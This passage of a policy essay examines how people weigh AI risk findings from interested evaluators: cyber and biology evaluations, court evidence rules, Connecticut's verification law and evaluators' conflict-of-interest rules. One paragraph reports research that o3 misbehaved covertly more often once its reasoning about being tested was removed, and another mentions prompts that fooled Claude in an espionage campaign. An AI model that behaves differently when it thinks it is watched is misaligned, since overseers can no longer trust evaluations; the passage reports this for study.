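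UK AISI warned that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. Both sides could therefore cite the tests accurately. Anthropic's supporters could point to the "step up" over earlier models, while the journalist Tom Quinn wrote that it was still unclear whether the model was the threat Anthropic claimed. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version, which the institute tested in May, finished the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial system in three.

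In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Its report, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Part of the earlier disagreement arose because some of the tests that showed the two models level were run on an early version of Mythos Preview, and others were too easy for both models to show a difference.

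Those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model exploits known flaws. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding new ones. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing had also funded far more searching. The startup AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools.

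The outside tests showed that Anthropic was right about exploiting flaws and that the sceptics had a point about finding them. There is no record of how many people changed their minds, but the tests shifted the dispute from Anthropic's motives to a narrower one about these two separate skills.

### A reassuring trial and its funders

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of experiment that 1a3orn had found missing. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group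 had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, 69% to 55%, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. With only nine people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They had planned for success rates of roughly 19% and 40%.

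This is the only one of the five cases in which anyone measured whether opinions changed. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a strong record of forecasting for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed. After learning the result, 65 of them again estimated the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had also seen one another's forecasts, so the trial may not explain all of the change. A small shift was reasonable, since the trial covered only one of the obstacles to making and using a biological weapon.

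The strongest objections came from people who were already worried about AI risk. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argued that AI would benefit experts long before novices, so a trial of novices would give a warning too late. It also noted that 40% of the AI group had never uploaded a picture, although models can often identify what has gone wrong from a photograph. Active Site didn't oversell the reassuring result. Its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, stresses both the positive trend and the lack of a significant difference.

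Hardly anyone asked who had funded the trial. One of the three funders was the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, whose members stood to benefit from a finding that their products don't help novices build viruses. The Forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The Forum had described this board as independent in *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. Employees of six AI companies had helped design or run the trial. Hong and colleagues disclosed these ties, said that the funders had no authority over the design, and declared no competing interests.

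Bak-Coleman and Bass would have emphasized such ties in an alarming study. But neither the forum post nor Parry and colleagues mention them. Nor do Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* or METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), in which one of the trial's senior authors gives its cost as $1.9 million. This suggests that reassuring findings face fewer questions about funding, although a single trial can't establish a general rule. Readers may also have felt less need to ask because Hong and colleagues registered their plan in advance and published their code. These precautions make it hard to slant an analysis unnoticed, but readers can't tell from them whether the board would have approved an alarming result as readily.

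### Neutrality, openness and prior belief

| Result | Source | Direction | What outsiders could check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot experiments, 2023 | Researchers funded by Open Philanthropy | Alarming | The method, which had no control group | An author conceded the gap |
| Virology test, 2025 | SecureBio | Alarming | Scores against human experts | xAI pledged safeguards |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic | Alarming | Almost nothing | Opinion stayed split |
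| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic, then UK AISI | Alarming | The model itself, for selected testers | The dispute narrowed |
| Novice biology trial, 2026 | Hong and colleagues | Reassuring | The plan, method and code | Forecasts of risk fell slightly |

Perceived neutrality only partly explains which findings people accepted. As it would predict, people broadly doubted Anthropic and believed UK AISI. But they did not question a trial that the industry helped to fund, and xAI was not wary of SecureBio, although concerns about neutrality would have given them reason to be. Neutrality seems to have mattered most when readers had little other evidence. Anthropic's motives dominated the argument about the espionage campaign, where it had published almost nothing that others could check, but became less prominent in the argument about Mythos Preview as test scores came in.

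Openness explains the five cases better than neutrality does, at least among specialists. It doesn't explain why a senator and a law firm accepted the espionage story on Anthropic's word. They may have assumed that a company wouldn't invent an attack. They were probably right, since even most critics disputed how autonomous the attack was, not whether it happened. Openness is also hard to separate from neutrality in this case, because Anthropic had a stake in the finding and also kept its evidence secret. A better comparison would need a neutral body that kept its evidence secret. CAISI's work on DeepSeek is only a partial example, because CAISI kept one test set private but published its method.

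Prior belief affected which faults people looked for. LeCun, a longstanding sceptic of AI catastrophe, saw the espionage report as a plot to bring about regulation, and people who feared engineered pandemics objected that the novice trial had tested the wrong participants. Both objections could still have been right. Most of the forecasters had expected AI to help, but far more of them lowered their estimate of the risk than raised it, which suggests that prior belief isn't the only influence. However, they were unusually careful readers, and almost half didn't change their estimates.

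### Secrecy and checking

Alarming findings are harder to publish openly than reassuring ones. Someone who shows that a model can help build a dangerous virus may have to publish part of the method to prove it, whereas a description of novices failing at harmless tasks reveals little that is dangerous. Readers who discount whatever they can't check will therefore tend to underestimate danger, but if they accept secrecy as an excuse, they will believe anyone who claims to know something too dangerous to share. One commenter who largely agreed with 1a3orn thought that the public case for extreme pandemics looked unimpressive partly because experts held back hazardous details.

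Anthropic could probably have published a good deal more without making another attack easier. It had good reason to withhold the exact prompts that fooled Claude, because they would have helped imitators. But explaining how it calculated the 80% to 90% figure would not have helped attackers. Anthropic also left out indicators of compromise, which are mainly useful to defenders, though they can also show hackers which of their tools and addresses to abandon.

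The need to keep a software flaw secret often ends once the maintainer has fixed it and users have installed the fix. The finder can then describe the flaw in full, and outsiders can judge whether it was serious. This is why Epoch AI could count vulnerabilities from public records, with some delay. In biology there is no such quick fix, so a method for making a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades.

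Participants in Hong and colleagues' study produced a virus that doesn't cause disease and worked with a harmless strain of bacteria, and the tasks together didn't form a usable recipe. This allowed the researchers to publish their method, but critics could still object that real weapons work is different. The researchers conceded that their results don't show whether a novice could complete a whole project without more expertise or resources.

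Another approach is to give a few outsiders access that the public doesn't have. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) proposes isolated test environments where evaluators could examine a model's internal workings but not take them away. Such access can change a result. When researchers from Apollo and OpenAI removed o3's reasoning about whether it was in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13% to 24%. Testers who saw only the model's answers couldn't have discovered this.

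The public still has to trust such an evaluator's account, but developers could reduce the problem by choosing at least one evaluator known to doubt the claim. If Anthropic had shown its 2023 biology results in confidence to a sceptical biologist, that biologist's agreement would have persuaded 1a3orn's readers more than another assurance from people who were already very worried about the risk.

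## How courts treat findings from interested evaluators

Courts can examine an evaluator's ties much more closely than the readers of a published report can. But no American court appears to have ruled on how much weight to give a private or government evaluation of a frontier AI model. Judges have heard from AI experts on other questions, and they have long dealt with interested evaluators in other fields. The closest comparison is software that interprets DNA, because its developers have done much of the research on whether it works.

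### What an expert has to show

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs experts in federal court. A witness first needs suitable knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The party calling the witness must then persuade the judge that each of four things is more likely than not:

1. The expert's knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a fact.
2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
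3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. The expert has applied those methods reliably to the case.

The rulemakers added the "more likely than not" standard to the rule in 2023. According to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), many courts had been leaving these requirements to the jury when they should have first decided whether the requirements were met.

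Courts judge reliability using factors from the 1993 Supreme Court case *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. They consider whether anyone can test the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards control its use and whether the field generally accepts it. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol would have trouble meeting these factors because it depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. METR's ties to OpenAI would hardly matter at this stage.

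Neither list mentions payment or independence. Courts usually treat an expert's bias as a question of weight (how much the jury believes the testimony) rather than admission (whether the jury hears it). One reason is that the parties pay nearly all experts, so a ban on paid ones would leave few witnesses. Another is that jurors understand money and loyalty without special training, though they may struggle to spot a bad statistical method. However, cross-examination works less well on witnesses who don't know they are biased, like the forensic experts whose scores shifted towards the side that hired them. Most states bar lawyers from paying an expert a fee that depends on the outcome, and OpenAI sets the same limit on paying its assessors.

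An evaluator's interests can affect whether a court admits its findings. When the *Daubert* case returned to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in 1995, the judges gave more weight to research that experts had done independently of the lawsuit. By that standard, a METR report published before anyone sued would get more weight than a study that OpenAI's lawyers commissioned for trial.

An evaluator's interests can also matter under the rule against hearsay. Courts normally exclude out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert, because the opponent cannot cross-examine whoever made them. In civil cases, an exception admits the factual findings of legally authorised government investigations unless the opponent shows that they are untrustworthy. The committee that drafted the exception listed possible problems of motivation among the grounds for doubt. A developer could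 therefore try to keep out a CAISI report by arguing that the White House had wanted a particular result. Private evaluators have no equivalent exception, so METR would usually have to send a witness.

Rule 706 lets a judge appoint a neutral expert. The judge can ask the parties for nominations, and the expert must report any findings to both sides. Either side can question the expert before trial, call the expert to testify, and cross-examine. In most civil cases the parties pay the expert in shares that the judge sets. This arrangement resembles the reform in Gujarat, where plants no longer chose or paid their own auditors. It would also make the expert less dependent on an AI developer for access, because the court could order a developer that is a party to the case to open its records. But judges rarely use the rule. In a Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993, only about a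 fifth of federal trial judges had ever appointed an expert. In an AI case, a judge might also struggle to find a qualified person whom both sides considered neutral.

### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 applies to human experts, but a party can present an AI system's output to a jury without calling an expert. For example, the witness may be a technician who runs a face-recognition program but doesn't know how it works. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's four requirements to such output.

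The proposal drew more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Evidence Rules Agenda Book*, 2026). The Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed a speculative future problem (Williams, *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, 2026). The American Bar Association also called the proposal redundant (LexVisio, *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

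In May 2026 the committee revised its draft of Rule 707 but decided not to advance it. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule is needed. The rule is not in force, and the revised version would need another round of public comment before it could take effect.

The rule would cover evidence that AI produces, so it wouldn't apply to most human testimony about an AI model's dangers. But its draft explanatory note, which Furman reproduces, would have judges consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system. They would also consider whether the opposing party and independent evaluators can access the system, for instance through research licences. Independent evaluation would then count towards admission, as one consideration among several.

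Draft Rule 707 could also matter when evaluators use one model to grade another. In August 2026, a group of authors in a San Francisco case argued that an expert's reliance on a language model for testing was no reason to exclude his opinion, according to Mealey's (2026). Rule 702 applies there because a person is vouching for the result. If nobody were, draft Rule 707 would ordinarily require an expert to explain it.

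### Stuart Russell in Musk v. OpenAI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is the most prominent AI safety expert to testify so far. Elon Musk's lawyers called him at $5,000 an hour in Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Sam Altman of betraying the company's charitable mission, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) in *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*. Local News Matters reported from a March hearing that OpenAI accepted Russell's credentials but argued that his opinions were merely personal views.

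Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled on the objection in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She admitted three of Russell's four opinions:

- AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
- It poses substantial risks unless people learn more about how it works and how to control it.
- Companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence despite the risks.

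The judge excluded the fourth, that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody adequately addressed them, because of estimates of the chance of human extinction. OpenAI's lawyer attributed to Russell a figure of 1% to 3% a year for ten years, or roughly 10% to 26% over the decade. Musk's side replied that Russell was citing industry leaders, not adopting their numbers. The judge held that an expert can't simply pass on other people's statements, and that unsupported figures like these risked unfairly prejudicing the jury.

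Russell's fee played no part in the judge's reasoning. She even counted his role in founding the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI as relevant experience, though METR's critics would probably call such a role an ideological tie. The ruling suggests that AI evaluators should worry more about relying on other people's data than about their affiliations. METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, drew on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. Experts may rely on such data if specialists in their field reasonably would, but a METR witness who had only repeated the scores would be vulnerable to the objection that succeeded against Russell.

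The same order restricted evidence about two outside reviews that OpenAI might have used to reassure the jury. The law firm WilmerHale had investigated Altman's dismissal. The judge allowed witnesses to mention that the company had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had conducted an "independent investigation" on which OpenAI relied. She also excluded the decisions of the California and Delaware attorneys general not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, partly because nobody from either office would be available for cross-examination. A developer wanting to tell a jury that METR or UK AISI had found its model safe would probably meet similar objections, unless someone from the evaluator testified.

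The jury rejected Musk's suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but little can be inferred from the verdict about what jurors thought of Russell. The judge had told the lawyers that the trial was not about AI's safety risks, and eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* points out that Russell's testimony did not show that OpenAI had broken a specific commitment.

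Another federal judge did weigh a government's claim about risk, though the claim was about a company, not a model. The Trump administration had treated Anthropic as a threat to national security. Judge Lin ruled against the administration, noting that officials were still discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos. "None of that is consistent with a genuine fear" of sabotage, she wrote, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals*. She judged the government's sincerity by its conduct and did not have to settle any technical dispute. A developer could make the same argument against a government evaluator whose colleagues were eager to buy the model it had called dangerous.

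### Evidence from related technology: DNA software

A swab from a gun may hold DNA from several people, in amounts too small for an analyst to separate by eye. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele calculate how likely the DNA readings would be if the suspect had contributed to the mixture and how likely if he had not, then report the first probability divided by the second. The earlier worked example used the same kind of ratio to compare evaluators' verdicts.

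In *United States v. Gissantaner*, police in Michigan found a pistol in a chest and charged Daniel Gissantaner, who had a felony record, with possessing it. STRmix, a DNA analysis program, calculated that the readings were 49 million times more likely if he had contributed to the DNA on the pistol than if he had not, though his supposed share was only 7% of a three-person mixture. The trial judge appointed two experts under Rule 706, but they disagreed about whether the result was reliable, and she excluded it.

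In 2021, the Sixth Circuit reversed a district judge who had excluded DNA evidence produced with the software STRmix. Gissantaner, the defendant, had objected that STRmix's developers helped write many of the studies supporting it. The court replied that peer review requires other scientists to have a chance to find flaws, and doesn't require independent authors. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had dealt with STRmix. In one study, the program correctly excluded people known not to be in a DNA mixture 99.1% of the time.

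The Sixth Circuit was right that a developer's involvement doesn't make a study wrong, and developers often know best how to test their product. But peer reviewers, like doctors reading an industry-funded drug trial, usually can't tell whether the authors left out other tests. The ruling would also help AI developers less than it seems to, because they usually publish their safety tests in system cards, without the journal peer review that the court relied on.

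In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey case from the same year, prosecutors had used TrueAllele to link Corey Pickett to a killing, and his lawyers wanted to examine the program's source code. Its maker, Cybergenetics, offered a supervised inspection on strict terms, including liability for $1 million if its secrets leaked.

An appeals court ordered a company to give the defence fuller access to the code of its forensic software under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it. The judges reasoned that a sound scientific method can still fail if the code contains mistakes, and that validation studies may not reveal them. Independent reviewers had already found errors in the code of other forensic tools, including a breath-testing device used in New Jersey. Since a protective order was available, the company's trade secrets were not a good enough reason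 to make the defence rely on its assurances.

The two rulings are compatible. The Sixth Circuit decided that a jury could hear a result supported by the developer's own research, while the New Jersey court decided that the defence could first look for faults in the tool. Together they suggest that an interested evaluator can testify but may have to let the other side examine its methods.

In an AI case, source code would probably be less useful than the test tasks, the scoring rules, the model's transcripts and a list of the tests the evaluator ran but didn't report. An opponent might also ask for the passages Anthropic removed from METR's November report. A protective order could let the opponent's expert read them while keeping them from the public. A lawsuit might also make evaluators and developers more careful about what they write down.

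### The 2016 review of forensic science

In September 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside scientists and engineers, reviewed methods that crime laboratories use to match samples to suspects. It considered a method valid only if studies with known correct answers had measured how often examiners make mistakes, and it wanted those studies to come from more than one research group.

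The council found no good evidence that experts can match bite marks to a person. It found only one suitable study on matching bullets to guns, in which the rate of false matches could have been as high as 1 in 46. Fingerprint analysis met the council's standard, but its error rate was higher than the council thought jurors were likely to expect.

The council also noted that developers had done most of the studies of DNA-mixture software. It thought this was appropriate as a start but wanted other groups to test the programs too. It considered the existing research sufficient to support their use on three-person mixtures only if the person in question had contributed at least 20% of the DNA. Five years later, after many more studies, the Sixth Circuit admitted a result based on a 7% share.

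The strongest resistance came from people who relied on the methods. The FBI disagreed with many of the conclusions, and Attorney General Loretta Lynch said the Justice Department would not adopt the recommendations on what courts should admit. The National District Attorneys Association, which represents prosecutors, accused the council of ignoring a large body of research and intruding on the courts' role. The council invited critics to send any studies it had missed, and the Justice Department eventually replied that it had none to add. In January 2021 the department still rejected the council's criteria for validity.

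The council had no obvious financial stake in whether a bullet matched a gun, but its neutrality wasn't enough to get the department to accept its findings, which would have caused the department trouble with current prosecutions and old convictions. The two also had a real disagreement about method. The department argued that black-box studies, which test examiners on samples with known answers, are not the only way to establish that a technique works.

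Courts were more receptive to the report but slow to act on it. Most judges still admitted fingerprint and firearms evidence, and many left it to lawyers to raise the report in cross-examination. A few limited what examiners could say. In *United States v. Tibbs* (2019), a judge in Washington, D.C. allowed a firearms examiner to testify only that he could not rule out the defendant's gun. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court held that an examiner should not have told jurors without qualification that the bullets came from a particular gun.

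The report also influenced the federal rules. After it was published, the rules committee took up forensic testimony, and in its note to the 2023 amendment it advised forensic experts to avoid claiming absolute certainty. The Justice Department disputed the findings and mostly stayed at the first degree on the scale of uptake. The rulemakers reached a mild form of the fifth degree after seven years.

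Judges might be willing to consider AI evaluators' findings sooner because they have no long-standing precedent on model safety to protect. Neutrality alone probably won't persuade a developer whose main product is at stake.

### What Connecticut's law does to the choice of evaluator

Courts usually decide for themselves what evidence to admit, but Connecticut's legislature has made part of that decision in advance. Its *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot programme for independent verification organisations (IVOs) that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. Developers can volunteer to have a model verified. If someone later sues over an injury or property damage, the developer can show the jury that verification, provided the harm falls within the scope the state approved for it. Kalkar and colleagues call this "evidentiary support" in their summary of American laws.

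The verification is not admissible and creates no presumption or defence when the attorney general or a state agency brings an enforcement action. The act also does not require a jury in a private suit to believe it. A developer loses the benefit of verification if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO about something important or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

An invented example shows how this affects the choice between a strict and a lenient IVO. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of facing a $100 million injury suit and a 50% chance of losing if sued, so its expected damages are $10 million. If jurors believe a verification, the developer's chance of losing falls to 40%. The lenient IVO costs $0.5 million and changes nothing about the model. The strict one costs $4 million, including repairs that cut the chance of a suit to 12%.

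| Developer's choice | Cost of verification | Expected damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | $0 | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| Strict IVO, jurors believe it | $4.0 million | $4.8 million | $8.8 million |
| Lenient IVO, jurors believe it | $0.5 million | $8.0 million | $8.5 million |
| Lenient IVO, jurors see through it | $0.5 million | $10.0 million | $10.5 million |

If verification had no value in court, the developer would have no reason to hire the lenient IVO, which would add $0.5 million to its costs and prevent no harm. The law makes the lenient IVO the cheapest option, but only if jurors can't tell it from the strict one. With these numbers, the strict IVO becomes the better choice for the developer once the injured person's lawyers have more than a 15% chance of exposing the lenient one.

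A claimant's lawyers would have good reason to discredit the independent verification organization (IVO), since doing so could win them the case. They could ask who paid it, how many models it had failed and what it hadn't examined. An IVO that looked only at what the developer chose to show would be "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them", a phrase Kalkar and colleagues quote from the Virginia survey of experts. However, many suits settle before a jury hears any of this, and a small claimant may not be able to afford an expert who can challenge the verification.

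The act also gives IVOs a reason to be careful, because the state can remove one if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and the failure reveals a serious weakness in its methods. But there may be up to five IVOs, each proposing its own definition of acceptable risk for the state to approve, so developers could look for the least demanding. The rule on corrections may also unintentionally favor lenient IVOs. A developer loses its evidence if it misses any change its IVO orders, so it runs more risk with an IVO that orders ten changes than with one that orders none.

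The benefit may also be smaller in federal court, where out-of-state developers can often move a case. Federal courts generally apply their own evidence rules even when the claim arises under state law. The hearsay rule could then bar a certificate offered on its own, and the developer might need someone from the IVO to testify. Cross-examining that witness would be the injured person's best chance to show that the IVO was lenient.

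Connecticut's consumer protection department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it begins. A suit over a verified model is unlikely to reach a jury by then, so the state will probably have to recommend whether to extend the scheme before anyone knows how jurors treat the evidence.

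## Rules on conflicts of interest

Most evaluations will never come before a judge, so nobody will cross-examine the evaluator about its ties, and rules written in advance have to deal with those ties instead. A rule can forbid a tie, remove the person who has it from the evaluation (recusal), or require the evaluator to disclose it so readers can decide how much it matters. AI evaluators have relied heavily on disclosure, while the older rules for accountants contain many more bans.

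### Rules that evaluators wrote

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations, on 4 December 2025. Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy, and with each evaluation it must disclose any potential conflicts and fill in a checklist. Transluce's *Governance* describes Transluce as the Forum's founder and chair, so an organisation that has to follow the standard also leads the group that issued it. American accountants also largely wrote their own rules until Congress created an oversight board in 2002, after Enron collapsed.

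The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, goes further than AEF-1. Under its conditions, developers should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, do other significant business with it, or offer it any reward that depends on its findings. The evaluator should have full editorial control, direct contact with the developer's board, and funding that would continue even if its report were unflattering. Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluation organisations signed the letter, but it is not binding.

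Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the same day. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, and since December 2025 it has run a joint business group with Anthropic that brings Claude to its clients. That looks like the other significant business the Forum wants to rule out. Accenture does much better on the criteria Anthropic published in October, under which an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Even if Accenture received Anthropic's whole $1 billion, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion revenue. METR takes no money from Anthropic but can't do its work there without Anthropic's permission, so it arguably does worse on operational dependence. A test of dependence favours large firms with many customers over small nonprofits with none, which would do better under a ban on other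 business.

Transluce wrote its *Independence and Transparency Policy* to satisfy AEF-1. Transluce accepts no money that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits. It may accept money from developers and their employees, but it discloses what share of its revenue they provide. In 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. METR refuses gifts from employees of the leading developers. Both organisations use AEF-1, so the standard evidently does not settle whether an evaluator may get more than a third of its income from employees of companies it might evaluate.

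Transluce's donors also complicate its pilot at OpenAI. Transluce received about five times as much money from employees of OpenAI's main rival as from OpenAI employees. If the donations have any influence, harshness towards OpenAI is at least as much of a concern as leniency.

Apollo Research has published some details of its internal policy on conflicts of interest. It refuses work whose pay depends on the outcome. It accepts no grants or investments outside its contracts from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation, and it refuses work that would misrepresent its results. The policy may include other rules.

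Apollo's business has since changed. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can make a profit while pursuing a stated public purpose. It expected that a nonprofit would struggle to meet growing demand for its work (Apollo Research, 2026). Apollo also set up a separate team to build safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. If OpenAI bought that software, Apollo would be selling to a company it evaluates, and the four published rules don't mention product sales. The rules also wouldn't stop Apollo from taking money from an investor who owns a large stake in OpenAI.

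### Legal rules

The American rules for auditors of listed companies start with a general requirement that the auditor appear independent to a reasonable investor who knows all the facts. They also ban specific conflicts. Audit staff, their spouses and their dependants may not own shares in the client. The firm can't accept a fee that depends on its findings, or keep the client's books and then audit them. A former employee of the client can't help audit any period when they worked there, and a client generally can't put a member of its audit team in a senior financial post until a year has passed.

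Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. It bans conflicts of interest in general terms and adds three specific limits. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after it. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Its fee can't depend on the result. A platform that receives anything other than a fully positive opinion has a month to say what it will do about the recommendations, and must justify rejecting any of them. None of the evaluators' own rules requires this of a developer.

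EU rules on AI models are less specific. Developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" for models that pose systemic risks. The appendix lists expertise, good information security and a willingness to protect commercial secrets as qualifications, but not shareholdings, family ties or past jobs. The European Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on what evaluators' qualifications and independence should involve, and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

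American states have also started to legislate. Yearly audits under Illinois's SB 315 begin in 2028, and the definition of an independent auditor will then matter a great deal. In California, the 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and revoke the designation of any that lost its independence from the industry. AB 1405, another California bill, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give people a way to report their misconduct. Enrolment would create a public record of complaints, which no AI evaluator has now, but it wouldn't make an auditor neutral.

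The table combines AEF-1 with the Forum's letter. "General ban" means that a rule forbids conflicts of interest without naming this one.

| Tie | AI Evaluator Forum | Transluce | Apollo Research | Article 37 | US company auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholdings | Disclose | Holds none itself; recuses staff with significant stakes | Recuses staff with a financial interest | General ban | Barred |
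| Pay tied to result | Barred | Not mentioned | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Past job at developer or client | Not on checklist | Staff report potential conflicts | Not mentioned | General ban | Can't audit the period worked there |
| Future job there | Not on checklist | Staff report potential conflicts | Not mentioned | General ban | One-year wait for senior financial posts |
| Family | Shares of spouse or dependant | Significant stakes of spouse or dependant | Not mentioned | General ban | Also covers some jobs held by parents, children and siblings |
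| Other services | Barred if significant | Allowed; share of revenue disclosed | Not mentioned | Related services barred for 12 months either side | Many barred |
| Funders' interests | No check on donors' stakes | Discloses money from developers and their staff | No side grants from those it evaluates | General ban | General test |
| Editorial control | Evaluator's | No funder has any | No misrepresentation of results | Platform may not unduly influence the audit | Auditor's own opinion |
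| Enforcement | None | Internal | Internal | Fines on the platform | Inspections, fines and bans |

The bottom row may be the most important. If METR broke AEF-1, it would lose some of its reputation, whereas an accounting firm that breaks the American rules can lose its right to audit listed companies. Even the letter's signatories think conditions like theirs should be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced".

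### One evaluator under four rules

Suppose an evaluator left a developer six months ago and sold all her shares, but her brother still works there. She now works for a nonprofit whose main donor owns a lot of the developer's stock, and the nonprofit wants her to lead an evaluation of the developer's new model.

| Tie | AEF-1 | Transluce's policy | Apollo's published rules | US auditor rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
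| Left six months ago | Missed by the checklist | Reported internally; recusal optional | Missed | Barred for the period she worked there |
| Brother's job | Missed by the checklist | Reported internally; recusal optional | Missed | Barred if he works on the accounts |
| Donor's stock | Missed | Missed | Missed | No specific rule |

She can truthfully answer "no" to AEF-1's question about staff who also work for the developer. AEF-1 also requires disclosure of potential conflicts in general, which could cover her old job and her brother, but only if she and her employer decide they are relevant, and people are bad at noticing their own biases.

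Transluce would expect her to report both and might put her work under extra scrutiny. It would have to recuse her only if she currently worked for the developer, or if she, her spouse or a dependant had a significant financial interest in the company. Apollo recuses people for financial interests, and she has none.

The American rules are stricter but depend on details. An auditor who worked for a company during part of last year couldn't audit that year's accounts, though she could audit next year's. If her brother worked there, she would be disqualified if he prepared or supervised the accounts, but not if he had an unrelated job such as running the canteen. The sensible equivalent in AI would be to ask whether an evaluator's relative works on the model or on the safety claims under review.

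None of the three AI policies covers a donor who invests in a developer but doesn't work there. Transluce, for example, discloses money only from developers and from people employed by them at the time of the gift. Yet the complaints by Gyges and Bass centred on donors with Anthropic stock. A rule could easily cover such donors by requiring an evaluator to name every funder that supplies more than a tenth of its income and to say whether that funder owns a large stake in the developer. The evaluator would have to rely on donors' answers, and some donors would probably refuse to give them.

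### The critique of AEF-1

Bak-Coleman opens his December critique with a similar invented case, in which a man gives his sister his shares in an AI company, leaves the company, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from one of its investors. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman argues that nothing on AEF-1's checklist would specifically catch any of this.

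Rules on conflicts of interest in other fields normally cover the past several years. The scientific journal *PNAS*, for example, counts interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. AEF-1's employment question covers only the present, so it does not cover a researcher who quit last month or one who is discussing a job that would start next month.

AEF-1 also forbids a developer from controlling the evaluator that assesses it, but lets a competitor do so. In principle, OpenAI could control the evaluator that assesses Anthropic, as long as the evaluator disclosed any shares that OpenAI held. When the main American associations of heart specialists write treatment guidelines, they count an expert's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a competing product. An expert with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

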